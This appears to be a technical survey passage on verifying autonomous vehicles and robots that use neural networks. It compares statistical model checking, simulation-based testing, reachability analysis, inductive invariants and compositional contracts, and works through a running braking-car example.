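For *ε* = 0.05 and *α* = 0.05, this is 738 runs. The number does not depend on how many components the system has or how complicated they are, which makes the method attractive for large co-simulations. However, dividing *ε* by ten multiplies the number of runs by a hundred.

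Nyman, Jensen and colleagues (2018) applied this to FMUs in *Integrating Tools*, using UPPAAL SMC, the statistical version of UPPAAL. They wrote the orchestration algorithm as a UPPAAL state machine and wrapped each FMU in another. In every cycle, each FMU proposes a step length, the algorithm takes the shortest, and the FMUs pass on their outputs in random order. UPPAAL SMC runs the whole system repeatedly and checks each run against a temporal-logic formula.

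Their example had three houses with two rooms each and a single heater that a controller moved from room to room. They asked, for instance, whether a certain room would ever stay below 20 °C for more than two hours, from the second day to the end of the week. After 738 runs, they put the probability between 21% and 31%. They also estimated, from 398 runs, a 50% to 60% probability that the warmest and coldest rooms would ever differ by more than two degrees. Earlier, *SoS contract verification using statistical model checking* (Mignogna, Mangeruca and colleagues, 2013) had connected a different statistical model checker, PLASMA, to a simulator that can import FMI components. PLASMA saves time by ending each run as soon as the monitor can determine whether the property holds.

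For driving and flight, the random inputs must include roads, weather and other traffic. Mitra and colleagues describe Scenic, a programming language in which a scenario is a probability distribution over objects, their positions and their movements. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, draws scenarios from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator such as CARLA, and supports falsification and statistical model checking. It can split some long scenarios into shorter ones, simulate these in parallel and combine the results without weakening the statistical guarantee.

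### A thousand clean runs of the braking car

A sample can easily miss a real hazard, as the braking car shows. Suppose the schedule is still Jacobi and *B* is still 14.9 m, and each camera error is independent and uniformly random between −2 m and +2 m. The positions of the pictures are also random.

At a distance *d* between 12.9 m and 16.9 m, the planner fails to brake if the error is greater than 14.9 − *d*. The chance of that is (*d* − 12.9)/4. In this range the camera takes four pictures, 1 m apart. Call their distances 12.9 + *w*, 13.9 + *w*, 14.9 + *w* and 15.9 + *w*, where *w* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that none of the four triggers braking is

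*w*/4 × (1 + *w*)/4 × (2 + *w*)/4 × (3 + *w*)/4

The next picture, at 11.9 + *w*, always triggers braking, but by the time the brakes take hold the car is 2 m closer. It needs 10 m, so it collides if *w* is less than 0.1. The probability of a collision is therefore

∫₀⁰·¹ *w*(1 + *w*)(2 + *w*)(3 + *w*)/256 d*w* = 0.0338/256 ≈ 0.00013

or about 1.3 runs in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 runs show no collision is (1 − 0.00013)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 88%. It would take about 22,700 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

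After 1,000 runs without a collision, the designer could correctly make the statistical claim that at most 3 runs in 1,000 collide, but would not learn that collisions are possible at this threshold. With *B* = 15 m, collisions are impossible because braking always starts more than 10 m from the obstacle. A designer who simulated both thresholds 1,000 times would most likely see no collisions with either and have no reason to prefer the safe one.

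The figure of 1.3 in 10,000 also depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose that low sun shifts every estimate in a run by the same amount, again uniform between −2 m and +2 m. Each single error has the same distribution as before, but a bad first estimate now means that all the others are bad too. A collision then requires an error *e* above 1.9 m and an unlucky picture position, whose chance is *e* − 1.9. The overall probability is

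∫₁.₉² (*e* − 1.9)/4 d*e* = 0.00125

which is more than nine times as high. Testing the perception network on separate photographs would not reveal this difference, because it lies in how the errors of successive pictures are related.

Sometimes no probability distribution is available for a component's behaviour. A supplier may promise only that the error stays within 2 m, or a standard may leave the order of two calls open. Nyman and colleagues allow FMUs to behave randomly but exclude any whose next step is undetermined and has no probability, because simulating such behaviour would have no meaningful interpretation. They assume that all orders in which FMUs pass on their outputs are equally likely. This helps show whether the order matters, but the resulting probability may not describe any real product. If one order is safe and another always causes a collision, random ordering gives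 a collision rate between 0% and 100%, while a product that always uses one of those two orders collides either never or every time. An average over the possible choices therefore cannot show whether any permitted choice leads to a collision.

### Making rare failures less rare

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in reality and correcting for this afterwards. In the braking example with independent errors, every collision requires a picture between 12.9 m and 13 m with an error of at least 1.9 m. The position has a 1 in 10 chance and the error a 1 in 40 chance, so the tester can force both in every run and count each collision as 1/400 of a collision.

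About 5.3% of these runs end in a collision, so 1,000 runs should produce about 53 collisions. Multiplying 53/1,000 by 1/400 gives 0.00013, the right answer. Ordinary sampling would need about 420,000 runs for the same precision.

The saving depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. A distribution that leaves out some of the failing inputs gives an estimate that is too low, often with no visible sign. For instance, a tester might draw only positive camera errors because these delay braking. But at 16 m, even a distance estimate that is 1 m too low does not trigger braking, so the tester would exclude many runs that end in a collision. For a real pipeline, engineers usually have to learn a suitable distribution from earlier runs. The method also requires control over the random inputs, which a compiled FMU that draws its own random numbers may not allow.

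Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to find the most likely paths to a failure. Such a path is more useful to a designer than one that depends on a very unlikely coincidence, but the method does not give the total probability of failure. Sadjina, Kyllingstad and Skjong, in *Decreasing Risk in the Design of Large Coupled Systems via Co-Simulation-Based Optimization*, propose it for co-simulations of ships such as autonomous ferries. They warn that many units cannot save and restore their states, and that coupling errors can distort the results that guide a search. They also argue that even when the units are black boxes, the connections between them and the values they exchange are visible and can help direct the search.

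### Whether the simulator can be trusted

All these methods test the simulated system. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator with easier conditions than reality hides real failures, while one with harsher conditions leads engineers to spend time on failures that could not happen on the road. The paper reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Most try to reduce it, often by making scenes or images look more realistic. The paper stresses that making simulated images closer to real ones does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would give the same result.

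When a pipeline includes a camera, simulated results depend heavily on how realistic the images are. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, driven around indoor tracks, with a detailed simulation of the same car and rooms. It also tested two mixtures: the real car steering by simulated sensor data, and the real car steering by real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and the real sensor data with virtual obstacles came closest to fully real tests. Driving a small car indoors is very different from driving in traffic, but engineers in industry describe the same problem. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that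 shadows, reflections and materials are expensive or difficult to reproduce. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception.

Comparing simulators with each other costs less than comparing them with road tests. In the SimFusion experiments, the simple and detailed simulators produced different pass-or-fail results in 21.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 37.7% for FrenetiX, a motion planner tested with another pair of simulators. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, so they agreed mostly on safe runs. In a sample of braking scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed when rerun in CARLA. The share is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because a search concentrates on difficult scenarios. However, more passing runs in the simple simulator would not have revealed these failures.

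Disagreement is also common among simulators that all render images. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three such simulators. They searched for failures using one or two of the simulators, and accepted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all five repetitions in each of the others. Of the failures found with one simulator, 47% met this criterion. With two simulators guiding the search together, 70% did, although the results for different pairs and systems ranged from 25% to 99%. Failures that occur in several simulators are less likely to be quirks of one program, but the programs can share a flaw, and two of these three were built on the same game engine, Unity.

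The same simulator can also give different results when an engineer repeats a run with identical inputs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes for a simulated robot that include the physics engine, rounding, image processing, variation in the network's computing time and message delays between programs. Estimates of how often this changes a verdict vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were unstable, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially unstable. At such rates, a single pass is weak evidence even about the simulated system, and a search may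 discard a dangerous scenario because it happened to pass once.

Regulators have begun to ask for evidence about the simulator itself. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let manufacturers support their safety case with simulation if they show that the tools are credible. Among other things, manufacturers must describe the remaining uncertainty and validate the tools for the intended use, since a tool that is credible for motorway braking in daylight may not be credible for pedestrians at night.

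### The real software and a failure to replay

Co-simulation is still attractive despite these limits, mainly because it runs the real perception network unaltered. It also runs the real planner, including any bugs that a mathematical model would leave out. Mitra and colleagues note that simulation also works with the complete software and hardware of an autonomous system, at a level of physical detail that formal models rarely reach.

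Each failure also comes with a trace that an engineer can replay. In SimFusion's braking scenario, the three numbers the search varies are enough to describe the failing situation. In the fifth run of the search above, the trace shows an estimate of 14.95 m, a threshold of 14.9 m and a delay of 0.2 s between picture and brakes. The engineer can see that a slightly higher threshold or a shorter delay would have prevented the collision, then change one of them and rerun the same case.

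If a simulator is not deterministic, rerunning it with the same inputs may not reproduce a failure. But a co-simulation can record every value the units exchange, including images. An engineer can then feed the recorded images back into the perception network and examine its mistake without running the rest of the simulation.

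## How an integrated formal model answers symbolic questions

A thousand simulated runs will usually fail to distinguish a braking threshold of 14.9 m, which allows a collision, from one of 15 m, which does not. A few lines of algebra on an integrated formal model distinguish the two and show how the lowest safe threshold depends on speed, camera error and delay.

### Writing the components as one model

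In such a model, each component is a relation, a condition on which inputs, state and outputs can occur together. For the braking car, let *d*ₖ and *v*ₖ be the true distance and speed when the camera takes picture *k*, *p*ₖ the network's estimate, and *b*ₖ the statement that the planner has commanded braking. Pictures are *h* seconds apart, the brakes slow the car by *a*, and a command takes *m* steps to reach them.

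| Component | Relation |
|---|---|
| Camera and network | *d*ₖ − *E* ≤ *p*ₖ ≤ *d*ₖ + *E* |
| Planner | *b*ₖ is true if *p*ₖ ≤ *B* or *b*ₖ₋₁ is true, and false otherwise |
| Car, if *b*ₖ₋ₘ is false | *d*ₖ₊₁ = *d*ₖ − *v*ₖ*h* and *v*ₖ₊₁ = *v*ₖ |
| Car, if *b*ₖ₋ₘ is true | *d*ₖ₊₁ = *d*ₖ − *v*ₖ*h* + *ah*²/2 and *v*ₖ₊₁ = *v*ₖ − *ah*, until the car stops |

The system is the conjunction of these relations, so a sequence of values is a possible run exactly when it satisfies all of them at every step. With *m* = 0, the model behaves like the Gauss-Seidel co-simulation, and with *m* = 2, it behaves like the Jacobi one.

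The camera's relation allows a range of estimates without assigning them probabilities. Fulton and Platzer (2018) defend this way of modelling in *Safe AI for CPS*, arguing that a safety analysis can't ignore a disturbance just because its probability is only 5%, since it may still occur during a long drive.

Components with distinct modes are easier to write as automata, or state machines. Their product is a single automaton in which each state combines one state from each component, and components that share a signal change state together. A planner with 5 modes, a perception module with 4 and a gearbox with 6 have a product of up to 120 states. The product of ten components with ten states each has up to ten billion. This growth, known as state explosion, limits every method that has to visit the states one by one.

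A hybrid automaton adds continuous change. Each mode has its own differential equations and a condition for staying in it, and each transition has a condition for taking it. Jiang's *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems* gives the classic example of a thermostat. While the heater is on, the temperature *x* changes at the rate *K*(*ρ* − *x*), and the automaton can stay in this mode only while *x* is at most 23. The braking car has a cruising mode with constant speed, a braking mode in which the speed falls at the rate *a*, and a stopped mode. A neural network can be part of the same model. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes Verisig, a tool that turns some networks into hybrid systems so that an existing hybrid-system tool can analyse the network and the machine together. Real components rarely come in one notation,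 though, and translating them is a separate task.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking copies the relations once for every step and adds the requirement that something goes wrong:

Init(*s*₀) and Step(*s*₀, *s*₁) and … and Step(*s*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ) and (Bad(*s*₁) or … or Bad(*s*ₙ))

Here *s*ₖ stands for all the values at step *k*, including any commands still on their way to the brakes. A constraint solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds describe a run with a collision, and if it proves there are none, no run of *n* steps has a collision.

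Suppose the braking car starts between 17 and 20 m from the obstacle and a command takes 2 steps to reach the brakes. After at most 8 steps, the car takes a picture that is certain to trigger braking. The brakes take hold 2 steps later, and the car stops after another 20, so 30 steps cover every run. For *B* = 14.9 m, the solver can return a start at 17.95 m with every estimate 2 m too high, which ends in a collision. For *B* = 15 m, it finds that the formula has no solution, which proves that no run of the model ends in a collision.

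Neural networks make the formula much harder. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on a positive input *x* unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Tran and Xiang show how to write this with a variable *δ* that is either 0 or 1 and a number *M* larger than any value in the network:

*y* ≥ *x*,  *y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≤ *x* + *Mδ*,  *y* ≤ *M*(1 − *δ*)

If *δ* is 0, the output *y* must equal *x*, and if *δ* is 1, *y* must be zero. A network of 100 such neurons adds one two-way choice per neuron per step, or 5,000 in a formula that covers 50 steps. Solvers can rule out many combinations early, but verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. According to Tran and Xiang, some of the earliest work could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. Later work used iSAT3, a solver that accepts exponentials and cosines, but still ran into state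 explosion.

A bounded check also covers only the steps in the formula. That is enough for a car that comes to a stop within 30 steps, but not for a lane-keeping system that may run for hours.

### A condition that every step preserves

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start, still holds after any step from a state where it holds, and rules out the bad state. By induction, the condition holds throughout every run, so no run can reach the bad state in any number of steps.

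For the braking car without delay, a natural candidate is that the distance left exceeds the distance needed to stop, *d* > *v*²/(2*a*). While the car brakes, both sides shrink by the same amount, so the condition stays true. The difficult case is a picture that does not trigger braking. Its estimate was above *B*, so the true distance was more than *B* − *E*. The car then travels *vh* before the next picture, which leaves more than *B* − *E* − *vh*. The invariant survives this step if

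*B* − *E* − *vh* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of *m* steps, the car also needs room to travel *mvh* at full speed before the brakes take hold. The invariant becomes *d* > *v*²/(2*a*) + *rvh*, where *r* equals *m* until the planner commands braking and then counts down to zero. During the countdown, each step uses up *vh* of distance and lowers *r* by one, so the condition stays true. A picture that doesn't trigger braking now has to leave *mvh* more room, which gives

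***B* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vh*(1 + *m*) + *E***

The terms on the right are the stopping distance, the distance covered between pictures and during the delay, and the perception error. At 10 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a picture every 0.1 s, the inequality becomes *B* ≥ 11 + *E* without delay and *B* ≥ 13 + *E* with two steps of delay. The invariant must also hold at the start, so with two steps of delay the first picture must be taken more than 12 m from the obstacle.

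The condition is also exact. If *B* is any lower, a car can take a picture just over *B* − *E* metres away, with an estimate that is *E* too high, and start braking too late. A designer can solve the same inequality for whichever quantity is still open:

| Question | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest safe threshold for *E* = 2 m? | *B* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vh*(1 + *m*) + *E* | 13 m without delay, 15 m with two steps |
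| Largest tolerable error for *B* = 14 m? | *E* ≤ *B* − *v*²/(2*a*) − *vh*(1 + *m*) | 3 m without delay, 1 m with two steps |
| Longest tolerable delay for *B* = 14 m and *E* = 2 m? | *m* ≤ (*B* − *E* − *v*²/(2*a*))/(*vh*) − 1 | One step |
| Highest safe speed for *B* = 30 m, *E* = 2 m and two steps of delay? | *v*² + 3*v* ≤ 280 | About 15.3 m/s |

For *B* = 14.9 m and two steps of delay, the largest tolerable error is 1.9 m. The camera's 2 m error exceeds this by 10 cm, and that excess alone causes the collisions at that threshold. A simulation needs a new set of runs for each combination of speed, error, delay and threshold, whereas one derivation covers them all. A designer comparing cameras can see from the derivation that each extra metre of error requires another metre of threshold, whatever the other values are.

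The derivation also shows that the only assumption needed about the estimate is its upper limit, because an estimate that is too low makes the car brake early and never causes a collision with the obstacle. To prevent such collisions, the camera's supplier therefore has to guarantee only that estimates are not too high, although repeated early braking causes other problems.

Fulton and Platzer give a harder version of the same problem, in which the car may also accelerate and an unknown disturbance changes its acceleration. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop after accelerating at the maximum rate, with the worst disturbance, for a full reaction time *T*. If acceleration and disturbance are both zero, their condition reduces to a distance greater than *v*²/(2*a*) + *vT*, which is the braking condition for a perfect camera with *T* = *h*(1 + *m*).

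Finding the invariant was easy here because the physics is simple. Fulton and Platzer point out that the general problem for such programs is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks each step of a proof, but people have to supply some of the ideas. The survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* adds that either continuous motion or switching between modes can make the problem undecidable by itself.

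### Following sets of states

The third method, set propagation, needs no invariant. It starts with all permitted initial states and computes the set of commands the controller could give in them. It then computes the set of states the car could reach under those commands, and repeats this for each step. If no reachable set contains a bad state, the system is safe for the period covered.

In one case of the braking example without delay, *B* = 13 m and the car starts more than 16 m and at most 17 m from the obstacle. Depending on the camera errors, the car begins to brake at any of five successive pictures, so the calculation has to follow five sets of braking cars. Those that brake first stop 4 to 5 m short of the obstacle, and those that brake last stop up to 1 m short. No set reaches the obstacle, and the designer also learns how much room the cautious threshold can waste.

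In larger systems, the number of sets can grow at every step, because each ReLU neuron may split a set into a part where the neuron's input is positive and a part where it is negative. Most tools therefore merge sets or enclose them in simpler shapes, which over-approximates the reachable states and can cause false alarms.

For example, suppose a lane-keeping car starts at most 1 m from the centre of its lane, and its controller corrects half of the remaining offset at each step. After ten steps, the car is within 1 mm of the centre. But a tool that stores only the range of positions (−1 to 1 m) and the range of corrections (−0.5 to 0.5 m) does not record which correction belongs to which position. It must therefore include the case of a car 1 m to the left that steers another 0.5 m to the left. The calculated range grows by half at every step and reaches almost 58 m on either side after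 ten steps. The tool then warns that the car may leave the road, although no real run comes close to doing so.

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, avoid this by describing positions and commands with the same variables, so that each command stays linked to the states that produce it. They use star sets, in which every point is a centre point plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear limits on the weights. They tested the method on an emergency-braking system with a neural controller, using a linear model of the car they had fitted to CARLA data. They checked whether the time to collision always stays above a safe limit.

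Tran and colleagues mapped all the starting conditions from which the braking system is safe. Their exact method may have to track more sets after each step, while a version that needs less computation merges them into one. An older method that did not track commands and states together proved nothing because its error grew too quickly.

### What current tools can prove

The annual ARCH competition compares tools for this task on the same problems and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools that attempted 12 problems in which a neural network controls a machine. The table gives some results for the three tools that model a controller acting at fixed intervals.

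| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows down | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Simple car: reach a goal within 10 s | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | Proved, 7.1 s |
| Aeroplane: stay within set limits for 2 s | Violation, 6.8 s | Violation, 6.1 s | Violation, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, one of two controllers: stay within set limits for 1 s | No answer | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
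| Quadrotor: climb to a set height and stay there | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | No answer | No result given | No answer |

The cruise-control problem is the closest to the braking example. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 s. The proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds within the stated ranges. However, the network receives the true distance and speed, so the problem includes no camera or perception error. Adding images makes the model far larger.

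"No answer" usually means that the reachable set became too large to exclude a violation. For the quadrotor, simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove this only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its reachable set, in the report's words, "explodes over time". In these cases, the tools can't distinguish an overcautious calculation from a real danger. A violation reported by CORA is more reliable. CORA first searches random simulations for a violation, then recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, because rounding can make ordinary simulations wrong.

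Dividing the starting states into smaller sets often removes false alarms but takes more computation. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts, which helps explain why it took almost an hour. Training controllers that are easier to verify may be a better remedy. In a navigation problem, CORA took 412 s to verify a conventionally trained network but 2.3 s for one that its developers had trained on sets of states instead of single points.

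Some proofs also depend on simplified assumptions about how people behave. In an aircraft problem, a neural network tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with different accelerations. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved safety assuming the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. It found a violation assuming the pilot always chooses the worst one, so the safety proof would mislead anyone who overlooked its assumption about the pilot.

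Sasaki and colleagues report that none of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, although tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. Analysing a network in a closed loop is harder because each step adds error to the set of states passed to the next. The report suggests that frequent control steps are one reason most tools failed on a problem in which a cart balances a pole. The network in that problem acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 times. CORA succeeded only with each starting range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

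Progress is slow by one measure, because the returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025 on the same 12 problems. But JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

Most of these proofs also cover only a few seconds of simulated time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which studies a taxiing aircraft, notes that a tool can instead divide the states into a finite number of regions and reason about runs of unlimited length. The regions have to be small enough to avoid false alarms, and their number grows rapidly with the number of variables.

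### Putting computation time into the model

A proof that omits computation time, like a co-simulation with the wrong schedule, may describe a safer car than the real one. For *E* = 2 m, *B* = 13 m can be proved safe in a model without delay, but a car with a 0.2 s delay needs *B* = 15 m.

Assuming ideal timing can also make a system that meets its requirement appear to fail. In the ARCH competition's single-pendulum problem, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, which assumes that the controller acts continuously, found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

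*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured how artificial delays affect collision rates in networks that drive a car directly from its sensors. With delays of up to 100 ms, collision rates ranged from 0 to 25%, depending on the network. At 200 ms, they ranged from 83% to 100%. A small timing error can therefore invalidate an otherwise careful analysis.

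If the delay is not a whole number of steps, the braking condition becomes

*B* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*(*h* + *L*) + *E*

where *h* is the longest gap between pictures and *L* the longest delay. If each picture may come up to 10 ms early or late relative to a fixed timetable, the gap can reach 0.12 s, and the lowest safe threshold rises by 0.2 m. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) adds that the delay starts when the obstacle appears, so it includes the time the network needs to detect it. If the braking car's network can miss the obstacle in up to three successive pictures, *B* has to be 3 m higher.

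Engineers can also start from the longest acceptable delay and divide it among the components. In an example from *Refining Timing Uncertainty from Logical Time Specification to Operation* (2026), the limits on execution times, irregular start times and communication delays ensure the whole chain reacts within 30 ms. Each supplier can then work to its own limits.

Calculating the delay requires a model of the computer, because a program may have to wait for others. *Physics-Aware Mixed-Criticality Systems Design via End-to-End Verification of CPS* (Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) models a racing car whose control software needs 40 ms of computation and starts every 50 ms. Waiting for other tasks could raise the response time to 130 ms, and at high speed the car then crashed. At 91 ms, it stayed on the track. Shortening the response time only when the car strayed from the centre line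 was also enough, and the shorter time applied for an average of 1.5 s in each 100 s run.

*Soteria* (2025), a later paper by the same group (Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues), splits the analysis into two parts. It computes the longest delay from a model of the tasks and their scheduler, then uses that delay in a model of the controller, the vehicle and its surroundings. In a cruise-control example, the control task takes 10 ms but may first wait 5 ms for another task, so the longest delay is 15 ms. Because the method checks particular surroundings instead of the worst imaginable ones, a safe result on one road does not show that the car is safe on a new one. With the same delay, a car that is safe on one racing track could crash on another.

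The two parts also give different kinds of evidence. UPPAAL can prove properties of the timing model, but the model with the car's differential equations requires statistical model checking. In the cruise-control example, with the car ahead limited to 50 mph, statistical model checking put the chance of a crash at at least 14% for a controller that acts once a second. For a controller that acts five times a second, the lower limit was zero, which is compatible with safety but does not prove it.

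## Building one model from components in different languages

The formal model of the braking car fits in a short table because every relation in it uses the same notation. In a real composite pipeline, the planner may be a C++ program, the car's motion a set of differential equations, and the perception component a trained network stored as a file of weights. Each has its own analysis tools. FMI lets such parts run together without translation because their simulators only have to exchange values. A proof about the whole system also needs a common semantics for the parts.

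### What a translation has to preserve

Suppose an engineer translates a planner into another language and proves there that it never causes a collision. The proof carries over to the original if every run of the original has a counterpart in the translation, and every collision in the original also counts as a collision in the translation. The translation may over-approximate the original, but this can cause false alarms.

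Combining components written in different languages into one model can easily lose timing information. A program gives the order of its actions, differential equations describe every instant, and a typical perception network has no clock. A model that records only the order of picture, estimate, command and braking represents a car whose brake commands take effect at once the same way as one with a two-step delay, even though the delayed car needs a higher threshold.

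Numbers also cause problems, because many proofs treat them as exact while the computer in the car rounds them. Networks usually work with rescaled inputs, such as values between 0 and 1 instead of distances in metres, so a property stated in metres must be rescaled the same way before a tool can check it on the network.

### Translating everything into CSP

RoboChart is a diagram language for robot control software. Engineers draw state machines, group them into controllers and connect the controllers. RoboTool then translates the diagram into CSP, the notation for interacting processes. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) describes this translation for a chemical-detecting robot with one controller that analyses gas readings and another that handles movement. Each state, state machine and controller becomes a CSP process, and extra processes keep track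 of the variables.

The whole program is then a single process, which a model checker such as FDR can examine. An engineer can check whether the program can get stuck or reach a certain state, or whether it refines another model, meaning that it does only what the other model permits. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), the engineer chooses between an untimed translation and a timed one, in a dialect called tock-CSP, for each check. Simple checks require no knowledge of CSP, but more complex comparisons do.

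*Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, added neural components to RoboChart so that engineers could prove properties that depend on both the network and the ordinary software. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, by Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), defined these components in Circus, an extended form of CSP. The translation breaks each neuron into small processes. One process per incoming connection multiplies the value it receives by the connection's weight. Another adds up the products and the neuron's constant term, applies the ReLU function and sends the result to the next layer. A separate process rescales the network's inputs and outputs, so the rest of the software can interact with the network as it would with an ordinary controller.

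FDR cannot handle real numbers, so Attala and colleagues use the theorem prover Isabelle for these models. They also need a looser notion of correctness, since a trained network rarely computes exactly what its specification demands. They let the values on chosen channels differ from the specification by up to a tolerance *ε*, while everything else, including the order of events, still has to match. For controllers that read all their inputs, produce their outputs and remember nothing between cycles, they proved that one condition is enough:

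|network(*x*) − specification(*x*)| ≤ *ε* for every permitted input *x*

This condition concerns the network alone, so a specialised solver called Marabou can check it. The method divides the input range into intervals and requires a specification *F* that increases with its inputs. On an interval from *a* to *b*, the specification lies between *F*(*a*) and *F*(*b*). Marabou searches the interval for an input at which the network's output is above *F*(*a*) + *ε* or below *F*(*b*) − *ε*, up to a tiny margin required by the solver. If it finds none, the network stays within the tolerance *ε* of the specification on that interval. A smaller tolerance requires more intervals.

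The case study is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance itself. In a thesis at the University of York, Attala (2024) had replaced one of its conventional controllers with a neural network. The network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. Marabou and Isabelle together established a tolerance of 0.085, with values scaled between 0 and 1 and each input range divided into 100 intervals.

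The network is small and the error is fairly large. The theorem compares one controller with another, and its proof does not include the physics that determines whether a Segway stays upright when its controller is off by 0.085. The toolchain was also unfinished. Some steps were still done by hand, and the automatic translation into the form used for proofs in Isabelle was still in progress.

### Joining separate proofs with contracts

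An alternative is to leave every component in its own language, check each with whatever method suits it, and combine only the conclusions. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, do this for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which programs called nodes send each other messages. Each node gets a contract with an assumption *A* about its inputs and a guarantee *G* about its outputs:

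if *A*(input) holds, then eventually *G*(output) holds

If each node's guarantee in a chain implies the next node's assumption, then whenever the first node's assumption holds, the last node's guarantee will eventually hold. Similar rules cover a node that sends output to several others and a node that takes input from several others.

The researchers applied the method to a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They reduced its software to four nodes and checked each in a different way.

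| Node | What it guarantees | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It outputs a single estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | It reports arrival when the rover is at the commanded position | 47 simulated runs |
| Agent | It inspects the waypoints in turn and heads for the exit if radiation is dangerous | Model checking |
| Radiation sensor | It labels readings green below 120, red from 250 and orange in between | Proof by hand |

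The evidence for navigation is the weakest. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average, which Luckcuck and colleagues accepted because they had set the navigation software's tolerance to 25 cm in each direction. But the worst run ended 43 cm away, well beyond the roughly 35 cm that the tolerance allows when the rover misses by 25 cm in both directions. The paper's standard deviation of 4 mm can't be right, since a single result of 43 cm in 47 runs implies more than 3 cm. A rule that combines contracts assumes that navigation meets its guarantee, so the conclusion about the whole rover doesn't reflect any of this uncertainty.

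Model checking the agent exposed a gap between the contract and its translation into a checkable property. The contract says that the agent inspects waypoint *i* if it is there and hasn't inspected it yet, but the "inspect" action in the agent's program does not name a waypoint. A program could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the translated property, because the inspection at waypoint 5 would count. The researchers added a version that uses the agent's own record of the waypoints it has inspected. They also had to replace coordinates with waypoint numbers, because the model checker handles decimals poorly. "The rover is at waypoint 4" became "the agent was heading for waypoint 4 and the navigation software reported success", so a rover that stops well short still counts as having arrived if the software wrongly reports success.

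Luckcuck and colleagues state that the link between the contracts and the individual checks is not formal, and they applied the combination rules by hand. The contracts leave out some things that matter for safety. The localisation contract requires one position but does not require it to be correct. The contracts also use the word "eventually", which sets no deadline, so a car that eventually brakes may do so after hitting the obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that developers could later refine "eventually" into real-time limits.

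Closed loops are harder still, because the basic rules assume that contracts do not depend on each other in a circle. In a self-driving car they often do, since perception and control rely on each other. The paper includes a rule for loops, but this rule assumes that every node finishes with a correct result. The paper does not cover the invariants that a loop usually needs, which it leaves to future work.

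A tool called Vanda turns the guarantees into monitors that check messages while the robot runs, to catch any remaining errors. Over 30 runs, the monitors added negligible time to the rover's round. They check guarantees but not assumptions, so when a node fails because its surroundings broke an assumption, the monitor reports the failure but not its cause.

Contracts let researchers switch methods when one reaches its limit. In earlier work on an inspection rover, some of the same researchers could not use a model checker to verify the planner on grids larger than 4 by 4. They switched to a proof-based method that covers grids of any size, but had to apply it to a simplified planner instead of the original model.

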